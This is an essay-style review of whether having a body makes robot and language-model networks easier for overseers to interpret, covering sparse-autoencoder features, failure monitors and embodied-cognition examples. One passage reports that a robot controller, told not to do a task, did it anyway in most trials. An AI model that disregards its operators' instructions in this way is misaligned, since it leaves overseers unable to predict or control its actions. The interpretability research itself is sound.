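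The researchers sampled ten vectors from each layer of PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model, and ten from each layer of π0, a robot controller based on it. For each vector, they checked whether at least four of its top 30 words shared a theme. Such themes were about as common in the robot controller as in the original model. Robot training had converted fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions. Many of the rest still represented clear concepts, although the controller outputs only movements.

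Much of what is readable in π0 was therefore there before it had a body. This counts against the first premise, that a learner's body and environment largely fix what it represents. For example, one of PaliGemma's vectors favours the names of stock-photo websites, which nobody would predict from the robot's body. π0 also appears to have acquired its concepts through language first and movement second, the order that Pezzulo and colleagues thought was wrong.

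The second stage connected some of these words to movement. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a version of π0 on recordings of an arm carrying a toy penguin at various heights and a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. When the researchers boosted neurons associated with "low", the arm carried the penguin lower. Boosting the "slow" neurons produced the slowest commands, but the arm didn't carry them out. In this test it followed only the ordinary commands, while the researchers recorded what each altered version would have done. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. The researchers suggest the network may already have treated its normal movement as high and fast.

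These interventions are good evidence that a concept from language can influence a robot's behaviour. But they depend on choosing the right neurons by the words associated with them, which is risky. The researchers warn that a cluster of "slow" neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector associated with "up" in one setting may have a different effect in another.

### Naming what the robot is doing

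Words are a poor guide to some of what a robot has to represent, such as whether its gripper is near a particular bowl. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, looked for this sort of content with sparse autoencoders. They first drew up a list of concepts, divided into states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". Then they tested each feature against the list using two quantities:

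precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|, recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

where F is the set of moments when the feature is active and C is the set of moments when the concept is true. Suppose a feature is active at 100 moments, and the gripper is about to close at 92 of them. Its precision is 0.92. If the gripper is about to close at 400 moments altogether, its recall is only 0.23. A name counted as reliable only if its precision was at least 0.9 on attempts that had played no part in choosing it.

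The researchers applied this test to three robot controllers. The strictest version used OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, and included a task new to the autoencoder. Some names for states and some for decisions passed. No individual neuron passed for any concept, and neither did random directions or features from an untrained copy of the network. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, 81–83% of the named features reappeared. Barez and colleagues report a much smaller share for features in general, but features whose names pass the test are probably more stable than most.

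The features also influenced behaviour. When the researchers fixed one named feature of OpenVLA at a high value, the arm moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts, compared with at most 25% before the change. These features seem to have the kind of names an overseer would want, ones that hold in new situations and are confirmed by intervention.

But the same intervention on π0.5, a successor of π0, moved the arm the wrong way. Boosting the feature for movement along the positive x axis reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature's name still accurately described when it was active. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversed effect for every direction that predicted the decision, including those found by ordinary probes, so they attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes decisions. An overseer could therefore read the network correctly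 and still make the robot's behavior worse by trying to correct it.

Such features might help explain why a robot failed. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network computed the bowl's position incorrectly or issued the command to close too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the command seems to have come too early. The researchers built a monitor based on this idea and used a language model to turn its output into a short diagnosis.

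In simulation, the monitor was very good at detecting failures with OpenVLA and π0.5. On π0.5, the probability that it gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one was 0.991. A monitor that used the network's raw activity instead of named features scored 0.988, so naming the features didn't reduce accuracy but wasn't necessary for detection. With the third controller, LingBot-VLA, the named monitor scored only 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on another, where chance is 0.5. The researchers could score only the opening of each of these attempts, and on the first task most failures came later. On a physical robot, where operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, neither monitor was reliably better than chance.

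The diagnoses were much less accurate. They identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA, about a third of cases with π0.5 in simulation, and three of the eight failures the researchers could score when the physical robot tried to put a pot and its lid on a stove. The researchers blame their list of concepts, which didn't cover enough stages of the task. This is plausible, but it exposes a limitation of the method. An autoencoder is supposed to find features that nobody thought to look for, and this procedure keeps only those that match a prepared list.

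If a named feature never activates, the monitor's diagnosis is that the network didn't represent the concept, but the inactive feature is weak evidence of that. The naming rule sets a minimum recall to exclude chance matches, then picks the remaining name with the highest recall, so a feature can miss some of the moments when its concept applies. On the physical robot, a linear probe could decode every concept on the list from both main parts of the network.

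### Are most of the features memorised?

Ahmed and colleagues disagree with an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, who also applied sparse autoencoders to OpenVLA and π0.5. Swann's team found interpretable features that could steer the robots, but concluded that most features were memorised, meaning they responded to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. They found that at most one in ten features was general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA.

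Ahmed's team blames Swann's method. A controller processes each moment as many tokens, which represent image patches, words of the instruction and parts of the coming action. Swann's team averaged these into one vector before training the autoencoder, whereas Ahmed's team kept them separate.

Independent evidence suggests that averaging loses important information. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced part of π0.5's internal activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue its task. When the autoencoder worked on the average of the 50 action tokens, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance. The average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. A summary can therefore capture nearly all the variance in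 a network's activity and still omit information the robot needs.

This supports Ahmed's objection but doesn't settle the dispute. Ahmed's team showed that many features are general, while Swann claimed that most are memorised. A large autoencoder could easily contain many general features and even more memorised ones.

### Playing back one task during another

Grant and colleagues also tested whether robot controllers represent tasks or just places to go. They recorded a network's internal activity during one task, then inserted it back into the network while the robot viewed a different scene and followed a different instruction. If the activity represented "pick up the cup", the robot might look for a cup in the new scene, but if it represented a route, the arm would repeat the old movement.

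The arm mostly repeated the old movement. With π0.5, it followed the path of the inserted task in 99.6% of cases. The result also held on a physical arm. The researchers recorded activity with an object in one place, then moved the object 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing. The researchers conclude that the controllers learn motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why moving objects slightly can ruin the controllers' performance.

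The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers inserted the activity at layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's 18-layer action expert, the part that generates movements. By that point, a network that had correctly located the cup would already have converted its position into a movement, so playing back the activity would repeat that movement whether or not earlier layers represented the cup as an object. On the physical robot, the arm did go to the displaced object when nobody interfered, so something in the network was tracking it. The failures with displaced objects are still good evidence of brittleness, but the playback doesn't establish their cause.

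The figures for the other networks are also less uniform than they first appear. The override rate was 99.8% for a model called X-VLA, but this excludes the 60% of steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally. For GR00T N1.5, it was 57% by one measure and 6.7% by another.

The study's findings about instructions are more troubling for an overseer. In every controller that takes instructions, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the instruction is part of the input. But the controllers often ignored the instruction when the scene suggested what to do. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts. An overseer who decoded the instruction and assumed that the robot would obey it would have been wrong nearly every time. The instruction mattered much more in scenes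 that allowed several tasks.

### What robot training adds

The word-based features in π0 seem to come from its language model, but robot training also adds readable content. SmolVLA, another controller in Grant's study, has a pretrained vision-language part and a separate action expert. Probes recovered the physical state of the scene much better from the action expert, with a score of 0.58 compared with 0.13. In π0.5, the goal of the task was easier to decode from the vision-language part, at 76% accuracy compared with 63%. These results come from different models, but they suggest that the vision-language part mostly supplies the goal, while the action expert represents where things are.

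This is some of the best evidence in favour of the hypothesis. Training on robot data does seem to produce physical content that people can decode. However, an action expert's task requires information about where things are, so the task may explain this content just as well as the body does. Ahmed's team also found that even single, unprocessed coordinates in the action experts tracked directions of movement, but this isn't surprising so close to the output, where the network is about to issue the movement command. Features for states such as "bowl grasped" are more convincing evidence, because they aren't simply early copies of a command.

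A robot controller with no language model would help to separate the two sources, language and robot data. Grant's study includes one, the 80-million-parameter ACT. ACT clearly relied on its camera images, since masking one region reduced its success at passing a cube between two arms from 100% to 10%. But the playback intervention had no effect on ACT's movements, so it doesn't show how the network represents a task. Ahmed's untrained copy of OpenVLA doesn't separate the sources either, because it has learned from neither. A more useful baseline would be the same vision-language model just before robot training.

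### Reading predictions

A feature that encodes the gripper's current state covers only half of a world model, which also needs a rule for how things change. Many vision-language-action models map images directly to movements and don't have to predict what the world will look like afterwards. World action models generate an internal version of the future as well as an action, so they are a better place to look for predictions.

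*Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to both kinds of model and sorts the features into three groups. Memorised features respond to particular episodes, objects or parts of a movement. Reactive features describe the current situation, such as the robot lifting something, and recur across many episodes. Predictive features give evidence about what comes next, and the paper focuses on them particularly in the parts of world action models that represent the future.

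A feature can qualify as predictive if it becomes active before a later stage of the task or correlates with later actions. These criteria are a sensible way to find candidates, but they can't show on their own that the network is predicting anything. A hand close to a cup usually grasps it soon afterwards, so a feature that only detects closeness would also become active before the grasp. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the planned action and keeping the scene the same. If the new plan is to push the cup away, a feature that represents the predicted grasp should switch off, while one that represents closeness should stay on.

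A network can develop predictive features without a robot body. If it were trained to predict the next frames of films, it would need internal states that anticipate where a rolling ball will go. Like the passive learners in Klindt and colleagues' theorem, it would lack only data on the effects of its own choices. So if embodiment makes predictions easier to read, the advantage should be clearest for features that change with the planned action, and smaller for features that would develop from watching alone.

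### Five networks for one arm

A controlled test of the hypothesis would change the body but keep the architecture, model size, and amount and variety of training data the same. The experiments on OIST's block-stacking arm and on vision-language-action models don't do this. The closest comparison comes from X-VLA, which followed the inserted task 99.8% of the time in one simulated benchmark and 54.2% of the time with a WidowX arm in another. The tasks and scenes changed along with the arm, so we can't attribute the difference to the body.

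Grant's study does include the opposite comparison, where the body stays the same and the network changes. All five vision-language-action models controlled the same simulated arm in the LIBERO benchmark. The table shows how often they succeeded at one set of LIBERO tasks with the normal instruction and with a blank one. It also shows how often they succeeded when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced part of their activity, both with the action tokens kept separate and with the tokens averaged.

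| Network | Parameters | Normal / blank instruction | Separate / averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 91% / 32% | 81% / 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 100% / 96% | 80% / 7% |
| X-VLA | 1 billion | 100% / 60% | 51% / 80% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 89% / 0% | 67% / 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 93% / 70% | 80% / 83% |

With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT worked almost as well as usual, while SmolVLA failed every time. Averaging the tokens disabled π0.5, made no difference to SmolVLA and helped X-VLA. Some of these differences depend on the technique, since the collapse in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers put the reconstruction back in a different way. Even so, someone who had learned to read one of these networks would have to start again with the next, although both controlled the same arm.

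The networks had more in common at a coarser level. Using autoencoders, the researchers found 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space, and the lists for the five models overlapped heavily. This roughly fits the first premise, because when the body and the tasks are the same, many of the same things are worth representing. But some of the overlap reflects what the researchers chose to look for, which was features that distinguished tasks involving a given concept from tasks that didn't.

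The five models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But it does show that networks can share a body and a set of tasks and still store or use information differently. An overseer could reasonably expect all five to represent whether the gripper is holding something. But the overseer couldn't work out from the arm alone which layer to examine, whether to average the tokens, or whether boosting a feature for "right" would move the arm left.

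## What can an overseer miss when the body does part of the work?

Someone who could read one of those five networks perfectly would know what command it sends to the arm in any situation, but not what the arm does next, because that also depends on the motors, the joints and whatever the gripper is touching. According to embodied cognition, the body and its surroundings help produce intelligent behaviour. If so, reading the network reveals only part of what produces that behaviour, which is an objection to the hypothesis.

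A simple leg shows how this could mislead an overseer. A bump pushes the leg a distance x out of line. A springy tendon pulls it back, and so does a motor, because the network senses the displacement and responds. The total force on the leg is

F = −(k_body + k_net) x

where k_body is the stiffness of the tendon and k_net is the strength of the network's response. With a tendon of 8 newtons per centimetre and a network response of 2, the leg resists bumps exactly as well as one with no tendon and a network response of 10. Someone who read only the two networks would think the second robot was five times steadier.

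### Brooks's argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to use the world as its own model, took this line of thought much further. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody understands human-level intelligence well enough to divide it into the right parts. Engineers should therefore build simple but complete creatures, add one ability at a time, and test each addition in the real world.
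2. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that sense and move well than it then took to produce language and reasoning. Sensing and moving are therefore probably the hard part.
3. A creature can sense and move well using many simple processes that run in parallel, each linking sensors to motors. It needs no central model, because it can always look at the world again.
4. Engineers therefore shouldn't build most of an intelligent system out of explicit models of the world.

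Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. One part of its controller drove it up to a can but sent no message to the part that moved the arm. The arm started reaching when it detected that the wheels had stopped. An overseer who searched the controller for a signal meaning "can found" would have been looking in the wrong place, because the arm got that information from the wheels stopping.

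The evolutionary premise was only partly right. Sensing and moving did turn out to be hard for machines, but language models learned to reason without first learning to do either. The claim that a creature can always look again is a bigger problem, because it fails when the thing that matters is out of sight or hasn't happened yet. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a direct reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) accepts that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argues that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts. Clark and Toribio made the best-known version of this objection in *Doing without representing?*, with their idea of representation-hungry tasks, such as choosing a route to a cup in another room.

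Facchin (2026) defends the opponents of representation in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, but concedes that their earlier answers failed to convince the other side.

The objection to Brooks seems right about planning, but it helps an overseer less than one might expect. It shows that information about the absent cup has to persist somewhere, but that information need not be in the network, or be readable there. A robot that sees a cup disappear behind a box could keep its head turned towards the box. The angle of its neck would then store where the cup went, and someone who turned the head during an inspection would erase that information.

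### Bodies that help and bodies that compute

Researchers often call the body's contribution morphological computation. Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez introduced the idea in *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition* as a response to a tradition of studying only the controller or the nervous system. On a popular definition, the body performs processes that the brain would otherwise have to perform. Müller and Hoffmann reviewed the standard examples in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017) and concluded that the body usually just makes control or perception easier, and almost never computes anything.

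The most famous example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs with a small torso and arms. It has no motors, sensors or electronics, but its leg lengths, foot shape and distribution of mass let it walk down a gentle slope. Engineers later added a few motors and sensors and a simple reflex controller to make a robot that could walk on level ground. The controller contains very little about how to walk, so an overseer could read all of it and still not understand the robot's gait.

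Elastic muscles and tendons help in a similar way. When a running dog's paw lands on a stone, they give a little and spring back, which starts to correct the stride before the brain can respond. Müller and Hoffmann describe this self-stabilisation as a mechanical feedback loop that cancels small disturbances. Elasticity can also make control harder, as it did when the iCub's cables stretched and left its limbs slightly out of place.

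The body's work here isn't computation under the definition that Müller and Hoffmann find most useful, which counts a physical system as a computer only if someone uses it to solve an abstract problem. The user encodes the problem in the system's physical state, lets the state change, and decodes the answer. Nobody decodes an answer from a passive walker. The gecko is an even clearer case. Without its special feet, it would fall off a smooth wall however large its brain was, so the feet can't be doing a calculation that the brain would otherwise do.

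These bodies can make an overseer's predictions wrong even though they don't compute. One robot gripper is a bag of ground coffee. The robot presses the bag onto an object, the grains flow around it, and a pump removes the air so that the grains lock in place. The gripper can pick up steel springs and raw eggs with no sensory feedback about their shape. This robot doesn't need to represent the shapes of cups, though an overseer might reasonably assume that a robot that can grasp any cup must do so.

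The fly's eye could mislead an auditor in another way. A fly can judge distance from how quickly things move across its eye as it flies, but the calculation depends on the sine of the angle between the object and the direction of flight. The eye's light-sensitive cells are packed more closely towards the front, which compensates for the sine, so the same motion-detecting circuit works everywhere in the eye. An auditor who examined only the circuit would find no correction for the angle and might wrongly report a fault.

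Müller and Hoffmann do accept one group of examples as real computation. Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation for Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, treat soft body parts as potential computing resources. In simulations of this approach, dozens of connected masses and springs transform an incoming signal, and training adjusts only a weighted sum of the results:

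y = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the length of spring i and wᵢ is its learned weight. With feedback, such a system can generate the rhythms for four different four-legged gaits. The weights are easy to list, but they reveal almost nothing without a model of how the springs move.

When a body only makes control easier, an engineer can often fill in what the network leaves out by measuring a stiffness, a mass or the spacing of some sensors. But if the body itself computes, the overseer has to model how it transforms signals over time. Such computation is still rare, and Müller and Hoffmann describe the demonstrations of it as proofs of concept.

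### Beer's shape-sorting agent

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyzes one simulated agent in unusual detail. The agent, a disc, slides left and right while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses how close an object is along each of seven rays. Its network has 14 neurons: seven for the rays, five in the middle and two for the motors. An evolutionary algorithm set the connections, scoring agents only on their final distance from the object. The best agent averaged 97% on 10,000 random trials.

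The agent first moves underneath the object, then sweeps from side to side. Under a circle the sweeps shrink until it stops, but under a diamond it eventually moves away. With x for the object's horizontal position relative to the agent and y for its height, the motion follows two equations:

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄), dy/dt = −3

where o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the motor neurons. Each movement changes x, which changes what the rays detect, which changes the next movement. The complete system therefore has 16 variables, 14 in the network and two outside it.

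Beer had to study the network together with the agent's body, because the network has no fixed response to a circle. When he held an object still at a height of 75, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At a height of 50 it did the opposite. The correct behaviour appears only when the object falls at the usual speed and the agent arrives at each height in the right internal state. Beer also swapped circles for diamonds in mid-fall to find out when the agent made its decision. The agent seemed to alternate between being committed and uncommitted until very late in the fall, so there was no single moment of decision.

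To explain this, Beer mapped the speed the agent would settle into if the object stopped at each possible position. The agent's movement lags behind this map because its neurons take time to respond. Circles end up in a central region where the agent stops moving. Wider objects enlarge the surrounding regions that push the agent away, so it usually misses the centre. The agent was therefore sorting objects mainly by width, with a boundary at about 33 units, between the circle's 30 and the diamond's 42.

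Beer also used the analysis to predict the agent's mistakes. He predicted that it would start catching diamonds again at two ranges of width beyond any it had met during evolution, and tests confirmed this. He also predicted that briefly cutting one connection during the last sweep would make the agent avoid circles, and it did. An overseer wants this sort of knowledge, and much of it came from studying the network and the falling objects as one system.

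Beer found no circle or corner detectors in the network, and no evidence that any combination of the middle neurons represented width. He didn't report training a probe, which might have found something but would have needed careful timing. By the end of a trial, a caught circle fills the agent's view and an avoided diamond has left it, so a probe used then could easily tell the shapes apart by detecting the result of the behaviour instead of its cause.

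Beer acknowledges that the task doesn't demand much internal representation, because the object is always in view. A robot that had to remember the shape after it disappeared might well need a more recognisable internal state. Still, the agent shows that a system can respond reliably to a human category without an internal part that corresponds to it. Müller and Hoffmann report that other researchers later evolved a system of masses and springs to replace the network in this task, which would leave an overseer with even less of a network to inspect.

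### A circuit whose diagram was incomplete

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit was hard to understand even though it was developed through contact with the physical world. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip whose logic cells a computer could rewire. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly modified a 10-by-10 block of cells and tested every version on the real chip, not in a simulation. The circuit had to output a steady five volts for one of two tones and zero for the other. This was difficult because it had no clock, and the tones' periods were about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell.

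After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson traced every wire that could affect the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and connections. He then held cells at constant values to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, but some of these had no wired path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged performance, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggests that neighbouring cells were affecting each other through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Someone with a complete and accurate wiring diagram would therefore have missed part of the mechanism.

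The tests on single cells were also misleading. In one corner, holding any one cell constant had too small an effect for the automatic test to detect, but holding all of them constant made a noticeable difference. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional faulty pulse. An overseer who deletes one feature of a network at a time could likewise overlook features that have a noticeable effect together.

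Thompson explains that engineers keep circuits understandable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts interact. The evolutionary algorithm had no such restrictions, so it could exploit any physical effect that improved the score. His result is good evidence that physical interaction can produce a solution that is hard to understand. It is weaker evidence about robots, because the unexpected physics was inside the processor, and robots' networks normally run on digital chips designed to prevent such effects. A more realistic risk is that a network trained on one physical arm comes to depend on the friction in that arm's elbow, which wouldn't appear in the network's weights even though an overseer could inspect all of them.

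### Inspecting the whole loop

A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that engineers can inspect the body too. They can record camera images, joint angles, motor currents and contact forces alongside the network's activity. They can also experiment on the body. If a push of 16 newtons moves the springy leg by 2 cm with its motor off, the tendon's stiffness is 8 newtons per centimetre. If the same push moves it by only 1.6 cm with the motor on, the total stiffness is 10 newtons per centimetre, so the network contributes 2. Beer's experiments with stationary and swapped objects similarly resembled causal interventions, except that he changed the environment instead of an internal state.

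A log would have cleared up the confusion about the two legs, but it contains only what somebody thought to measure. A sensor on the motor side of a springy cable can't measure how far the cable has stretched, and a record of every wire in Thompson's circuit would have left out the coupling between its cells.

Beer's analysis is also hard to repeat on a larger system. Even with only 14 neurons, he says it was impossible to characterise the full behaviour of all 16 variables. He succeeded by concentrating on the small fraction of states that the agent normally visits. Dividing each of his map's two coordinates into 100 steps would give 10,000 positions to examine. It takes 13 coordinates to describe an arm with seven joints and a cup that can be anywhere, at any angle. Even ten steps for each would give 10¹³ combinations, and checking one per millisecond would take more than 300 years.

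Analysing only normal behaviour avoids most of this work, but accidents often start in unusual states. Soft bodies make the analysis harder because they can change shape in so many ways. Hoffmann and Müller note in *Simple or complex bodies?* that engineers largely lack tools for designing bodies with control in mind, and that soft robots have made this more obvious. For now, an analysis as thorough as Beer's seems practical for a reflex, a single joint or a simple grasp. For a controller with billions of parameters, overseers will mostly have to test the network and the body together, in the conditions where people will use them.

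Bodies also change after the inspection. If wear halves the stiffness of the leg's tendon, the total falls from 10 to 6, and the 16-newton push now moves the leg by 2.7 cm. The network hasn't changed, so the earlier interpretation of it is still correct, but the earlier conclusion about the robot's stability isn't. If the network keeps learning, it might raise its response from 2 to 6. The robot would then behave as it did when it was new, but the interpretation would be out of date.

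Slack in a joint causes a different error. If a shoulder has two degrees of play, a hand half a metre from it can be off by 1.7 cm. If the only sensor is on the motor, the network's estimate of the hand's position will be wrong. Even if a probe reads that estimate perfectly, an overseer who trusts it will be wrong about where the hand is.

In Thompson's experiment, small physical changes affected how well a circuit worked. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although its wiring diagram was the same. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors outside it. Müller and Hoffmann similarly warn that solutions that rely on a particular body may not transfer to another.

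An overseer should therefore record the body and conditions an interpretation applies to, and test the interpretation again after repairs. This is especially important when a network's variables follow its motors, as with the coupled finger joints, because a repair that changes the motors can change what those variables mean.

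## What happens with large language models that have no body?

An overseer can inspect a large language model without also testing a mechanical body, where tendons could wear out or the network could come to depend on the friction in an elbow. But if the hypothesis is right, a language model should be harder to predict and inspect than a robot's network, because the overseer has no body from which to infer what the model represents.

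A language model may lack some knowledge because it has no body, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder to inspect. It might contain very little about how heavy a full cup feels and still store what it does contain in a form that people can easily decode.

### What text leaves out

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some questions, such as how pleasant or how concrete a thing is, didn't mention a particular sense or movement. Others were about how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five body parts. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience these things.

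GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. The researchers also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as much as people agreed with each other. The table shows how often the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
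|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movements | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

This standard is lenient because individuals have quirks, and a model that gives roughly the average answer will agree fairly well with everyone. That makes the failures on senses and movements quite convincing.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each kind of rating was associated with vision in the human data. This association accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, although neither newer model was trained on touch data. The newer models also differed in ways their makers haven't fully disclosed,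 but it isn't obvious why a general improvement would be concentrated in ratings related to sight.

So part of the gap closed when the models received pictures that people had taken, even though the models never acted themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap may be larger for movement because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having moved. If the first explanation is right, better descriptions of movement might close much of the gap without a body.

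These ratings date from 2023, and newer models do better. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on a similar task with 751 nouns. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87 for people. Larger models generally did better, although the senses remained a weak point.

The results were very different when the researchers let the models choose what to mention. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. They sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations, then checked whether people and models used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was only 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Neither larger models nor models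 trained on images closed the gap.

Compared with people, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Their overall amount of sensorimotor content was close to that of people, so it isn't clear that hands and cameras would supply what was most lacking. A humanoid robot that never feels hungry or afraid might have the same problem. The lack of a body may not be the only cause, since models were moderately closer to people before their makers trained them to follow instructions.

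### Language first or language last

Pezzulo and colleagues object that language models learn language first. A child has usually broken something before learning the word "fragile", whereas a language model first encounters the word in text. They also argue that brains reuse the mechanisms for moving around, handling objects and staying alive when they think about more abstract things.

Their best evidence for reuse comes from the brain's navigation system. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in a particular place. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch and let go when it reached a target pitch. Some of these same cells responded to particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. When they later compared the characters, activity in a nearby brain area showed a pattern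 resembling the one for navigating physical space.

These findings make it plausible that human abstract thought depends on systems that evolved for moving a body, but they don't show that each learner has to build those systems by moving. Pezzulo and colleagues report that some of this navigation activity appears before an animal has any experience navigating, so evolution must have supplied part of the structure. They also concede that nobody knows which features of biological learning are essential, and that active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of domains such as space.

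### GPT-5.1 in a robot

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) gave a language model a body after its training. GPT-5.1, which had learned from text and images, controlled a small two-wheeled robot with a camera but no sense of touch. At each step it received the latest picture, all earlier pictures and its earlier notes, then wrote a short explanation and chose to drive forward, reverse or turn.

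When asked to find and touch a toy penguin, GPT-5.1 succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't feel. When asked to knock the penguin over, GPT-5.1 succeeded in two of five trials. It found the penguin but didn't topple it in one trial, and never found it in the other two.

In one run, the robot drove forward until a penguin slightly to its left disappeared from view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin was now off to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees to find it. In another run, the robot drove into the penguin, backed up to check whether it had fallen, and hit it again because it was still standing. Purely reactive robots seemed inadequate for this sort of task.

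However, the notes already recorded that the penguin was on the left, so a simple rule to turn towards the side where the target was last seen would have worked too. The researchers didn't compare GPT-5.1 with such a rule, and they tested only its behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so outsiders can't check how much robot footage it contained. GPT-5.1 also steered badly, often driving forward when it should have turned. Still, these trials make it hard to maintain that a system must learn through its own body before it can find its way around a room.

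### Boards and maps

People have been reading world models from networks without bodies for several years. In 2022, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board, and recovered the state of the board from its internal activity. In 2023, other researchers found that language models contained approximate maps of the world, in the sense that a linear probe could recover the locations of places from the activity their names produced.

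Both results have complications. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes for the Othello board gave different results depending on whether researchers used the ordinary board or one that switched the colours according to whose turn it was. An overseer might therefore know exactly what to look for and still describe it in the wrong way. Li and colleagues note that statistics of which words appear together already contain a rough map, so the network may not have worked out the map itself. This matters less for inspection than for claims about what networks learn, because an overseer could predict the map from the text and then find it in the model.

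More recent work has also found traces of bodily experience. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine two Gemma 3 models. For most of the dimensions they tested, the best feature's activity correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. With 751 words, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.14 by chance. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own answers did, so the network contained information that its answers did not reflect.

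The researchers also turned features up to see whether this affected what the model wrote. Boosting a sensory feature increased sensorimotor answers by about 5%, and boosting a social one increased social answers by almost 15%. The features were not very specific, since some also responded to words outside their category. Gemma 3 can process images as well as text, so the features may not come from text alone. Although neither model had a body, researchers could still find something in them that corresponded to the senses.

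### One neuron at a time

Until recently, most researchers thought that individual neurons in large networks were too confusing to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

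In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of this evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly. In one older image network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were, with the same training data and network size.

This is one of the most informative comparisons for the hypothesis, even though neither network had a body. Changing the architecture while keeping the data the same made the network's last layer go from nearly unreadable to mostly readable. If the effect is as large as Cammarata reports, comparing a robot's network with a language model would mean little unless researchers also matched their architectures. He presents his broader conclusion as a working hypothesis.

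Other work supports parts of it for language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computations about as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. This is useful because a network's neurons stay the same, while retraining an autoencoder can produce different features.

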